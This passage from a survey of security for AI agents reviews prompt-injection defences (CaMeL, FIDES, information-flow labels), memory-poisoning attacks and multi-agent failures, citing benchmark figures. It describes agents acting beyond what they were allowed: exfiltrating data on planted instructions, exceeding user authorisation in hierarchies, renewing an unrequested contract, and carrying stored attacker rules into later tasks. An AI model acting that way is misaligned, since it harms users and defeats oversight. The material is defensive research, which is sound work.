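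Language models make this harder because nobody can be certain which parts of a model's context shaped its answer. The software therefore assumes they all did, and gives every answer and proposed action the combined label of the whole context. The result of a tool call inherits the labels of the action that requested it and of any data the tool read. The labels can only become stricter as a session goes on.

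Just before a tool runs, the software checks whether the decision to act came from a wholly trusted context and whether every recipient is allowed to read what the agent is about to send. A cautious developer can require an outgoing message to pass both checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) requires only one, so that a user can deliberately share a document with somebody new.

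Suppose Ana works at the company and Ben is a client. Ben's contract is trusted, and only Ana and Ben may read it. A stranger then sends Ana a message, which is untrusted and which only the stranger and Ana may read. Once the assistant has read both the contract and the message, its context is untrusted and only Ana may read it. Under the rule that Kolluri and colleagues use, the checks give these results.

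| Already read | Proposed action | Trusted decision? | Permitted reader? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Send it to Ben, as Ana asked | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Contract | Send it to a new solicitor, as Ana asked | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Contract and stranger's message | Send it to the stranger, as the message asked | No | No | Blocked |
| Contract and stranger's message | Send it to Ben, as Ana asked | No | No | Blocked |

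The software blocks the theft without evaluating the stranger's message, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. But the last row is a false alarm. Ana's request was harmless, and the software blocked it only because the assistant had read an unrelated message first.

### CaMeL: writing the plan first

One way to avoid such false alarms is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

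Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built on this in CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise the latest message in a thread that she shares with Ben and a supplier, and to send Ben the summary. CaMeL would handle it like this:

1. The privileged model sees only Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the message, has it summarised and sends the summary to Ben.
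2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the message and records where it came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which inherits those records.
4. Before sending, the interpreter passes the action, its inputs and their records to a policy, which returns "allow" or "deny".

An injection in the supplier's message can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to a program that already exists. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains why the separation needs the policy as well. If Ana had asked the assistant to write to whoever the message named, an attacker could have supplied their own address. The program would then have followed its plan correctly and sent the summary to the attacker. The policy stops this because the attacker isn't on the list of permitted readers.

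The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without access to the content its plan will handle. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't handle a request such as "do whatever Ben's email asks". It can write a program with branches, such as one reply if the message is a complaint and another if it isn't. Untrusted text may then determine which branch runs, but it can't create a new one.

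More complicated tasks give an attacker more branches to choose from. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a whole computer. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

### FIDES: hiding only what is risky

In Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.), the main model chooses each step as it goes, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data with stricter labels than the current context, the software stores the data under a name and shows the model only that name. The model can pass the named item to another tool without reading it, so the assistant could forward a stranger's message and still have a trusted context.

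If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can open the item, or it can have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. Opening the item makes the main model's context untrusted and restricts what it may do next. The separate model's answer also remains hidden, but a developer can let the main model act on it if it is short enough.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, the separate model checks emails for a meeting request and returns only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and participants into another hidden item, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading it. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an attacker's instructions. But a stranger could still cause a "yes" and put a meeting in Ana's calendar.

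### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

AgentDojo measures how many of 97 ordinary tasks an agent completes and how often it follows malicious instructions planted in the data it reads. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to test FIDES and a basic agent, both running on GPT-4o, each with and without the policy checks. The attack counts exclude cases the benchmark scored incorrectly. The completion rates are simple averages across the benchmark's four task groups, measured without attacks.

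| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic agent, no checks** | 152 | 84.3% |
| **Basic agent, checks** | 0 | 41.9% |
| **FIDES, no checks** | 21 | 60.6% |
| **FIDES, checks** | 0 | 50.0% |

The checks alone stopped every attack, but FIDES's hiding of risky data reduced how much they lowered task completion. On their own, the checks lowered completion by 42.4 points and the hiding lowered it by 23.7. If these effects simply added up, completion with both would be about 18%. It was actually 50%, about 32 points higher. Someone who had tested the safeguards only separately would have wrongly concluded that the combination was useless.

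The remaining loss in task completion depends on the type of work. In 44% of banking tasks, the right action depended on what the agent read, compared with 5% of office tasks. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The software treats this the same as obeying a prompt injection, so it blocked these tasks, as intended. Better models reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the basic agent with checks by an average of 16 points instead of 8.

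AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that their labels covered the attacks they tested. The zero in the attack column therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that a developer would get the labels right before knowing where the attacks would come from.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites a 77% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the benchmark's attacks. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed it as an exception to the "alarmingly little progress" he had seen on prompt injection in two and a half years.

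Later tests confirm that CaMeL is secure, but not that it achieves this with little loss in ordinary task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. SecureClaw itself completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4.1 and found that it let through 0.4% of attacks and completed 40% of ordinary tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, let through 5.4% of attacks and completed 82% of ordinary tasks.

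Both papers present systems that compete with CaMeL, and SecureClaw's comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, so neither is a neutral source. Even so, rates of 30%, 40% and 77% for the same design are too far apart for a developer to rely on any of them. CaMeL's usefulness evidently depends on the rest of the configuration, so a company would have to measure it on its own work.

AgentDojo has also become a weak test of security for the newest models. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two models from 2026 resisted all 20 attacks in a banking test without any added defence. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a system that lets the model reading untrusted text call tools when the labels permit it. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks in the messaging group even with their policies switched off. A score of zero successful attacks is now little evidence that one defence is better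 than another. Because the attacks are fixed, it also doesn't show how a model would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Asking people to approve exceptions

When flow control blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it, so the task can still be completed. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons ignored this and so overstated how much flow control limits agents. Those comparisons counted a task as complete for a protected agent only if it needed no approval, but let the unprotected agent do anything without approval. In practice, developers don't give unprotected agents that freedom. GitHub's coding assistant in one popular editor, for example, asks its user before every action that does more than read.

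They therefore counted how many approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, basic flow control cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, because the software asked only about actions it couldn't show to be safe. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but shows the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and, when nobody was available to approve actions, completed up to 9% more tasks. The increase in completed tasks is the more useful result for a company that wants to run agents overnight.

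PRUDENTIA avoids some approvals by letting the user vouch for data instead of actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and the agent can then do all ten. But vouching for the email makes everything in it trusted. If an attacker had slipped in an eleventh task, such as sending Ben's contract to a stranger, the agent could do that too. Separate approvals would at least have shown the user the stranger's address.

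These experiments don't show whether people would notice either danger. Kolluri and colleagues ran them without attacks and assumed the user approved each request, so they measured how often an agent interrupts, not how well people decide. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people into agreeing. A system that interrupts less might therefore get more careful answers, but each careless approval could also permit more.

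### When one protected agent calls another

Adding an affordance can open a path that flow control doesn't cover. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator assigned work to one agent that queried a database and another that sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of the job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

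The first agent and the orchestrator correctly handled the database's contents as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent therefore trusted the planted instruction and emailed the details, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has a source of untrusted data, provided that the agents' requests can include what they have read. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which can't depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planner.

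Each of five models faced 949 attacks. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL on each agent had crossed from one agent to another in the way described above. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL on each agent reduced completion by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the first reduction was 13.4 points and the second was less than one.

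When a developer expanding an agent's powers in steps connected it to another agent, the guarantee for the single agent no longer held, even though nothing inside either agent had changed. Extending the labels across the new channel restored the guarantee without anyone having to test every message the agents might exchange.

### Wrong labels and permitted harm

Flow rules cover combinations that nobody has tested, but one wrong label can undermine every combination that includes the mislabelled data. Suppose the company marks calendar entries as trusted because its staff keep the calendar, and forgets that outsiders can send invitations. A stranger could then put an instruction in an invitation, and the checks would treat any resulting action as the user's own decision. Adding more tools would let the stranger trigger more kinds of action.

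Secrecy labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have properly shared it with other people. Labels must also stay attached to any data the agent stores. *SPA* (2026) attempts this for agents that persist between requests.

Even correct labels track only the data itself, so an agent's actions can still reveal confidential information. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to offer a supplier a meeting only if a confidential budget exceeds £50,000. The invitation doesn't contain the figure, but a supplier who knows the condition learns from the invitation that the budget is above £50,000. Preventing this would roughly mean barring the agent from any action visible to outsiders once it has used secret data. Costa and colleagues accept the leak because an agent under that restriction could do very little.

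A policy may also check the wrong property of a request. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload reports to an approved service. When they cut off its network access, no attack did harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one experiment and 12 of 24 in another. They then added a program outside the restricted environment to send approved requests on the agent's behalf. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to the report, because the program checked only each request's destination.

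A filter that searched each request for complete lines from the secret file allowed all the ordinary uploads but missed two attacks that sent the secret value without the rest of its line. In principle, secrecy labels would do better, because a copied or encoded secret would still carry its list of permitted readers. The labels would fail if the company had listed the approved service as a reader of everything. The experiments are small and use a single model, but they show how restoring a useful function can reopen a route that an earlier safeguard had closed.

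Other harms don't involve a forbidden flow. A supplier may read the company's invoices and send its own, so an invoice with false bank details doesn't break any secrecy rule. The company could require payees to be on a trusted list. In the banking test in *aiAuthZ*, a list like this cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee.

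OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor is approved and the price is within the agent's limit, so every check on the payment could pass. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Labels on the data wouldn't reveal the problem, so the company would have to prevent it by limiting the agent to particular tasks or requiring approval for new commitments.

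## Persistent memory and the other affordances

The Rule of Two assumes that nothing carries over between sessions. Persistent memory breaks that assumption, so granting it also changes what the agent can do with its other permissions.

### What an agent keeps and who can write to it

| | What it holds | How long it lasts | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working context** | Everything the model sees in the current session | Until the session ends or the harness compacts it | The user, the harness and anyone whose text a tool returns |
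| **Stored notes** | Facts, preferences and instructions from past sessions | Until someone deletes or replaces them | The agent, or a separate model that summarises its sessions |
| **Retrieved records** | Old emails, documents and logs that a search brings back | As long as the collection exists | Anyone who can add to the collection, for example by sending an email |
| **Saved skills** | Procedures for repeating a task | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Developers, or the agent after it has done the task once |

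The email assistant writes its notes from whatever happened in a session, including strangers' messages, so a stranger can write to the notes indirectly without being able to open and edit them. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, placed harmful records directly in an agent's memory, but newer attacks don't need that access. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in ordinary business content, and the agents read the content and stored the instructions themselves.

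### How memory changes the other affordances

If an agent has persistent memory, a stranger's instruction can take effect weeks after the agent read it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent is then relying on a permission that no human gave, because untrusted text has become part of its trusted record.

Permissions held at different times can therefore interact. The company let its assistant send mail before adding memory. If the company had added memory first, strangers' instructions could have built up in the notes for weeks while the user read every draft and threw away the odd ones. The assistant could then have followed those instructions as soon as it had permission to send mail. A tester who retested the whole configuration at that point, but with empty notes, would have found nothing wrong.

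Memory can also lead an agent to repeat a mistake. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory that contained some misleading entries and added each new exchange to it. In one version, simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. GPT-5's rate of unsafe advice rose from 49% in the first round to 78% in the third, compared with 59% in the third round without the feedback.

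Agents that share a memory store can affect one another even if they never exchange messages. If the company's invoicing agent reads the email assistant's notes, a stranger who writes to the assistant could influence payments. A developer listing the agents' permissions might miss that the store is a channel between them.

### Two sessions that each obey the Rule of Two

Suppose the company divides the assistant's week to satisfy the Rule of Two. On Mondays, the assistant reads and answers mail from the public but has no access to contracts. On Tuesdays, it renews contracts and emails them to clients, but it reads messages only from colleagues.

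| | Reads untrusted text | Sees private data | Can change things or send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Tuesday** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Both, joined by a note** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Monday, a stranger messages the assistant, claiming that the company's auditors need a copy of every renewed contract and giving an address. The assistant has no contracts to send, so it saves the request in its notes. On Tuesday, it renews a contract, finds the note and sends a copy to the stranger. A reviewer who tested either session with empty notes would correctly find only two of the three properties.

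Information can also leak the other way. If the assistant writes a client's prices in its notes on Tuesday, those prices will be in its context the following Monday while it reads and answers strangers' mail.

The company can make the rule work again by giving each note the combined labels of everything that went into it, as information-flow control does within a session. Tuesday's session would then have all three properties as soon as it loaded Monday's note, and a person would have to approve the email. This requires the memory system to record where each note came from.

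### How often planted instructions resurface

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single planted instruction through five memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna received the instruction once, in a tool result, and then did a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session.

When the instruction was worded simply, the agent carried it out at least once in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Four of the five systems stored some form of the instruction almost every time, so most of the difference arose after storage. The A-MEM system retrieved the instruction in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti retrieved it in 33%.

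Yang and colleagues then had a second model improve the instruction's wording by trial and error, after which the agent acted on it in 30% to 71% of runs. The agent did so in the session where it first read the improved instruction in only 4% to 26% of runs. Later sessions offered more chances, seven or eight per run on average, but the rate per task was also higher in those sessions than in the first for all five systems. A developer who watched only the first session would have badly underestimated how often the agent acts on the instruction.

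The later sessions can look normal too. Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and the coding agent Claude Code, each with two models. Agents that had stored a planted rule followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In 56% of cases, on average, they followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping. An expense summary might be complete and tidy but name the wrong company as the payee.

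These figures don't show how often a passing message would affect the agent's later behavior, because the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow rule and the rates cover only cases in which it stored the planted rule. Commercial assistants are also vulnerable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted content got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false facts about a user, and that protective instructions in the prompt worked inconsistently.

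### The same agent with and without memory

A tester has to run the same agent with and without memory to learn what memory contributes. Xie and colleagues made this comparison in some of their tests, using memory that mixed correct and misleading entries. The table gives the share of unsafe results in the first round.

| | No memory | Simple memory | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice questions** | | | |
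| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 85% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 84% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 67% | 68% |
| **Tasks with tools** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 77% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 77% | 78% | 59% |

On advice questions, misleading memory made every model much less safe. On tasks with tools, the simple memory made almost no difference, and A-MEM lowered the failure rate by about 18 percentage points. Xie and colleagues conclude that the risks come from memory and not from gaps in the models' knowledge, but this comparison supports that conclusion only for the advice questions. Someone who saw only that an agent with memory failed 77% of its tool tasks might wrongly blame the memory.

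Because the researchers contaminated the memory on purpose, these tests also don't show how ordinary history affects an agent. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect without an attacker. The researchers saved a copy of an office assistant's memory after every 200 interactions. They gave the assistant the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting it store anything new, and compared its answers with those of an assistant that had no memory.

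Holding the requests constant matters because the work can become riskier over time. On a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company, violations rose both with and without memory as the company neared collapse and its mail became more sensitive. A company that only counted its assistant's leaks each month could wrongly attribute such a rise to memory.

Even when the requests stayed the same, memory generally caused more violations as the history grew. Violations reached 30% to 50% of requests in systems that searched widely through old material, but often stayed at 10% to 20% in a system that favoured recent material. A typical failure would be using one diabetic patient's records to answer another patient's question. Shuffling the history left most of the increase intact, so the amount of history mattered more than its order.

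These rates overstate everyday risk, because one set of requests had already caused violations in a pilot. A random set showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also counts only the violations that memory caused, not those it prevented.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar trend on OpenClaw and a comparable platform, SecLaw. Agents in all seven combinations of model and platform became more likely to expose passwords and other credentials as the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of routine history. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, but each condition had only 20 tests, so the difference is between two failures and six.

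### Permissions that nobody gave

Memory can change an agent's permissions by accident. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who may order lunches and coffee from a supplier. An approver later narrows the permission to lunches. Then a purchasing record, which cannot grant permissions, lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model updating the memory copies that category into the buyer's permission, and the agent later approves an order for refreshments.

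The experiment tested seven models as writers of memory and two as agents that acted on it. Neither agent made mistakes when its memory was correct. When a writer saw the whole history at once and produced a structured record of permissions, the agents carried out 0.8% of requests for forbidden actions. When the writer updated the record one batch of messages at a time, without seeing earlier messages again, the agents carried out 27.7%. Once a false permission was in memory, the agents acted on it in 99% of trials.

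Losing a claim's source can have the same effect. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 350 pairs of histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one history the user made the claim, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise an action, such as a third party's report. Across 49 combinations of model and memory design, the stored note gave the claim too much authority in an average of 17.8% of the histories where the claim didn't come from the user. One combination never made this error, but only because it stored none of those claims.

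A cautious user and cautious fellow agents may not make up for a memory that encourages risk. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varied an agent's memory, its user's messages and the messages of other agents, so that each encouraged caution, encouraged risk or did neither. The study ran 210 tasks with six models under 16 of the 27 possible combinations. Switching the memory from cautious to risky raised unauthorised disclosure by 36.8 points. When the memory was risky, adding a cautious user and cautious fellow agents raised the overall rate of harmful behaviour by 14.5 points.

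That increase occurred in all six models, and Luo and colleagues don't have an explanation for it. The harm also wasn't additive. Unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5% with no risky influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three. Every version of the agent had memory, so the experiment measures the effect of what the memory contains, not the effect of giving an agent memory.

### Whether a new agent predicts an old one

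A test with empty memory shows how an agent behaves when it is first deployed. Months later, the same agent can behave better or worse than it did in the test.

Testing an agent without accumulated history can make it seem safer or less safe than it would be in use. Ordinary history made the agents in Al-Tawaha's study less safe, and repeated updates created false permissions in Cerruti's. But when Yang and colleagues gave agents about 48 sessions of harmless history before the planted instruction arrived, the instruction had less influence in every memory system, probably because it had to compete with more notes. The agents acted on it in at most 5.3% of later tasks, although one system's agent did so at least once in 45% of runs.

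The effects also do not fade steadily. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared Claude Code's behaviour right after it read a planted rule with its behaviour four sessions later. For each of two models, nine cases went from harmful to harmless, but three went from harmless to harmful. Testing only right after Claude Code read the rule would have missed the later harm in those three cases.

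Some notes matter only rarely, so a short trial may never use them. And because the company's assistant keeps writing notes, it changes after it gets persistent memory even if nobody grants it anything else.

The company can still observe these changes by retesting the assistant's memory regularly. It could copy the assistant's notes every month and test the assistant with each copy on the same set of requests, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, with a version without notes for comparison. Before granting a new permission, it could run the tests with the assistant's current notes. This would show whether known kinds of failure were becoming more common, though a fixed set of requests could miss the effects of a note that the assistant didn't use for any of them.

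### What memory protects

Withholding memory also has drawbacks. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents completed over 80% of connected tasks spread over several sessions when they had an active memory system, and about 45% when they relied on a long context alone. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second agent that reminds the first of relevant facts and unfinished goals. When the second agent had no memory to draw on, the agent it advised did worse on airline customer-service tasks than an agent with no adviser.

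Some of an agent's memory is there to keep people safe. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) describes a system whose designers removed one kind of memory at a time. Without its record of past events, the system repeated a check on someone's location. Without its store of current facts, it couldn't check who had consented to what, and made two calls that broke policy. Without its record of outcomes, it reopened a request that somebody had already resolved.

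Saved skills can help too. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), agents that act in physical settings completed 28.1% of tasks safely when their memory supplied only general principles, and 48.7% when it turned past experience into procedures for handling a hazard. The email assistant also needs to store instructions such as a client's request never to discuss prices by email, or a colleague's correction of a wrong address. If the company switched memory off, users would have to repeat these every session, and someone would eventually forget.

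### Labels, expiry, review and resets

The best evidence is for labels that record where a note came from. Zhan and colleagues had a model trace each stored claim to its source message, then labelled the claim by who sent that message. In a test that covered both writing the memory and acting on it, the labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0%. The agent completed only about 40% of legitimate tasks, with or without the labels.

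*ClawMMU* (2026) combines labels in a similar way when an agent makes notes from other notes, and also lets the owner revoke a source. Each source has a counter, and each note records the counter value of every source it came from. Revoking a source raises its counter, which invalidates every note with the old value.

This matters because planted instructions spread to later notes. In Yang and colleagues' tests with improved wording, 37% to 63% of the sessions in which the instruction came back included a copy from a later note. Deleting the original note would have left those copies in place. Combined labels can cause false alarms here too, because one web page can make a whole summary untrusted.

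Labels also don't show when a permission is out of date. The buyer's permission to order coffee came from a proper approver, so its label would still look right after someone withdrew it. An expiry date would help, and the memory system that favoured recent material had low violation rates, which gives some indirect support for forgetting. But time alone isn't enough. In one of the systems that Yang's team tested, which keeps some notes permanently in view, the planted instruction was as effective after more than 30 sessions as in the first ten. Copies would also need the original's expiry date. The safest policy may be to let permissions expire and keep prohibitions, but none of these studies tested it.

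A person who saw only the text of the notes would struggle to judge them, since the same sentence might have come from the user or a stranger. Inspection can also miss planted rules. In one of Wang's experiments, which hid instructions in images, the agent made the choice the attacker wanted in six cases where a check of its memory had found no planted rule, though it also occasionally made that choice without an attack.

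Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for reviewing their own memory and correcting misleading entries. On advice questions, where the agents could also search the web, the tool reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers from 67% to 19%. On tool-use tasks, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 77% to 69% with a simple memory system but rose from 60% to 74% with another system, A-MEM. A developer who tested the correction tool with the simple system and then deployed it with A-MEM would have made the agent less safe.

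Resetting memory removes the good notes along with the bad. A less destructive method is to rebuild the notes from the original history. When Cerruti and colleagues did this after every three batches of messages, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, though the model writing the memory had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit may not last. In a smaller test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

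Rebuilding the notes also doesn't get rid of a planted instruction, because the stranger's message is still in the history. The company would have to find and remove that message first. *MemSecBench* (2026) includes this kind of selective repair in its 310 test cases, which follow harmful content from when an agent stores it, through its consequences, to its removal.

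## Experiments with many interacting agents

The last affordance on the company's list is contact with suppliers' agents. Staff can test the email assistant alone for months and still learn little about how it will handle another agent's messages or how that agent will respond to its replies.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of such groups by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as sellers in a market should. Seven factors can lead to these failures:

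- Information asymmetries: agents hold private information, which can lead to mistakes or deception.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents or connections greatly changes the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, or users' choices between products, favours undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't make promises that others have reason to believe.
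- Emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers gain new targets and methods.

Reid and colleagues cover the narrower case where one organisation controls all the agents. They describe six ways these agents can fail as a group and illustrate them with hypothetical examples. The table arranges the failures by what a test of a single agent would miss.

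| Missing from a single-agent test | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages carry errors and instructions | Cascading reliability failures, communication failures | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents buy materials and book trucks to match |
| Copies of one model fail alike | Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss a new kind of fraud |
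| No agent sees the whole task | Deficient theory of mind (misjudging what other agents know or will do) | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250%, which ends the surge |
| Agents respond to one another | Conformity bias, mixed motives | A planning group adopts one agent's plan for a social-media campaign and drops better alternatives |

The coalition test described earlier would catch the pricing failure only if somebody had already written a rule for it.

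### Three explanations for a worse result

Suppose 100 agents each do one task without communicating, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance that they all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. One agent doing 100 independent tasks would have the same chance. A tester who compared the 63% with the 1% for one agent doing one task could wrongly conclude that the agents had made one another worse.

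A shared weakness or a real interaction would produce a different pattern.

| | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents fail independently** | 63% | 1 |
| **Agents always fail together** | 1% | 1 |
| **Each independent failure spreads to two more agents** | 63% | About 3 |

When agents share a weakness, failures occur on fewer occasions, but all the agents fail at once. This undermines redundancy, as with the second agent that checks outgoing mail. If five agents vote and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% when they always make the same errors.

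A tester can separate the three explanations by running the same number of agents on the same tasks with the channels between them closed. If just as many fail, contact between them probably wasn't the cause. If the isolated agents tend to fail on the same tasks, they probably share a weakness. Using different models may help, but Reid and colleagues warn that models from different developers often have similar designs and overlapping training data.

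Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A steady loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite would produce that decline. The experiment shows that errors accumulate along a chain, but not that contact between agents makes them more likely, because one agent rewriting its own work eight times might do just as badly.

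### How errors and instructions spread

Experiments that vary group size can test whether a small trial predicts how a larger deployment will behave. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared groups of different sizes under the same communication rules, mix of models and attacks. The hallucination rate, a measure of unsupported claims, rose from 0.094 with three agents to 0.157 with twelve. The reproduction number, an epidemiological term for the average number of others each case infects, rose from 0.89 to 1.31. False claims tend to die out when this number is below 1 and spread when it is above 1, so a developer who tested only three agents could have missed the tendency of false claims to spread among twelve.

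In a second version, the system limited the influence of unreliable agents. Hallucination then rose less as the group grew, and the reproduction number stayed below 1 even with twelve agents. This safeguard changed how agents influenced one another without reducing their number, so their influence on one another probably caused part of the original rise.

Harmful instructions can also spread between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment, with networks of up to a million agents, in which one doctored image made agents ignore their safety training and pass the attack on. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew logarithmically with its size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, the attack would spread from one agent to more than a million in 20 steps.

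How developers organise a group of agents also matters. *MasDrift* (2026) compared single agents, networks of equals and hierarchies under a supervisor, using the same tasks, tools and models. Hierarchies completed more tasks but also exceeded the user's authorisation more often, which rarely happened without a supervisor. Deeper hierarchies completed still more tasks and carried more risk. When a hierarchy lost track of a user's restriction, it did so at the first handoff more than 70% of the time, whether it had one level or three. The extra levels mainly added agents that could act after the restriction was lost.

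A company could therefore find many of the lost restrictions in a small trial by reading the messages between agents. If it only counted forbidden actions, it could underestimate how many a deeper hierarchy would take.

Measurements of single agents can predict some of a group's behavior, so *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes too far in claiming that safety tests of single agents can't predict group dynamics. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), researchers measured how individual agents responded and used the results to predict how errors would spread through whole systems in ten subject areas. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.81, where 1 means a perfect match. But the average error in the predicted amount of spread ranged from 0.02 to 0.49, depending on the subject. A company could use such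 predictions to choose which agent to fix first, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a system's failure rate is below 5%.

Small simulations have their own biases. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested self-spreading ideas on a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents often recognised the same few names when they returned, which may have discouraged them from posting an idea again. The researchers still think ideas spread more easily in the simulation than on Moltbook, where posts are much more varied.

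### Does it matter whether agents know who coordinates them?

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested whether a hidden coordinator changes how agents behave. Each of the 365 runs used five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. The group had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator whose summaries reached the others as changes to "team policy", or no leader. Fukui tested each structure with both of two sets of instructions, one of which included a long list of ethical principles.

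In 180 runs, the agents discussed increasingly coercive demands from the system managing their shared home. The last demand was that they choose someone to send out into the cold. In the other 185 runs, they reviewed a software specification, and in 125 of those runs it contained three planted errors.

Fukui calculated a "dissociation index" for the discussions. It rises when agents make more private notes and use more protective words, and falls when they use more sexual words. Among groups with the ethical principles, those with a hidden coordinator scored 0.975 standard deviations higher than those with a visible leader (95% confidence interval 0.481 to 1.548).

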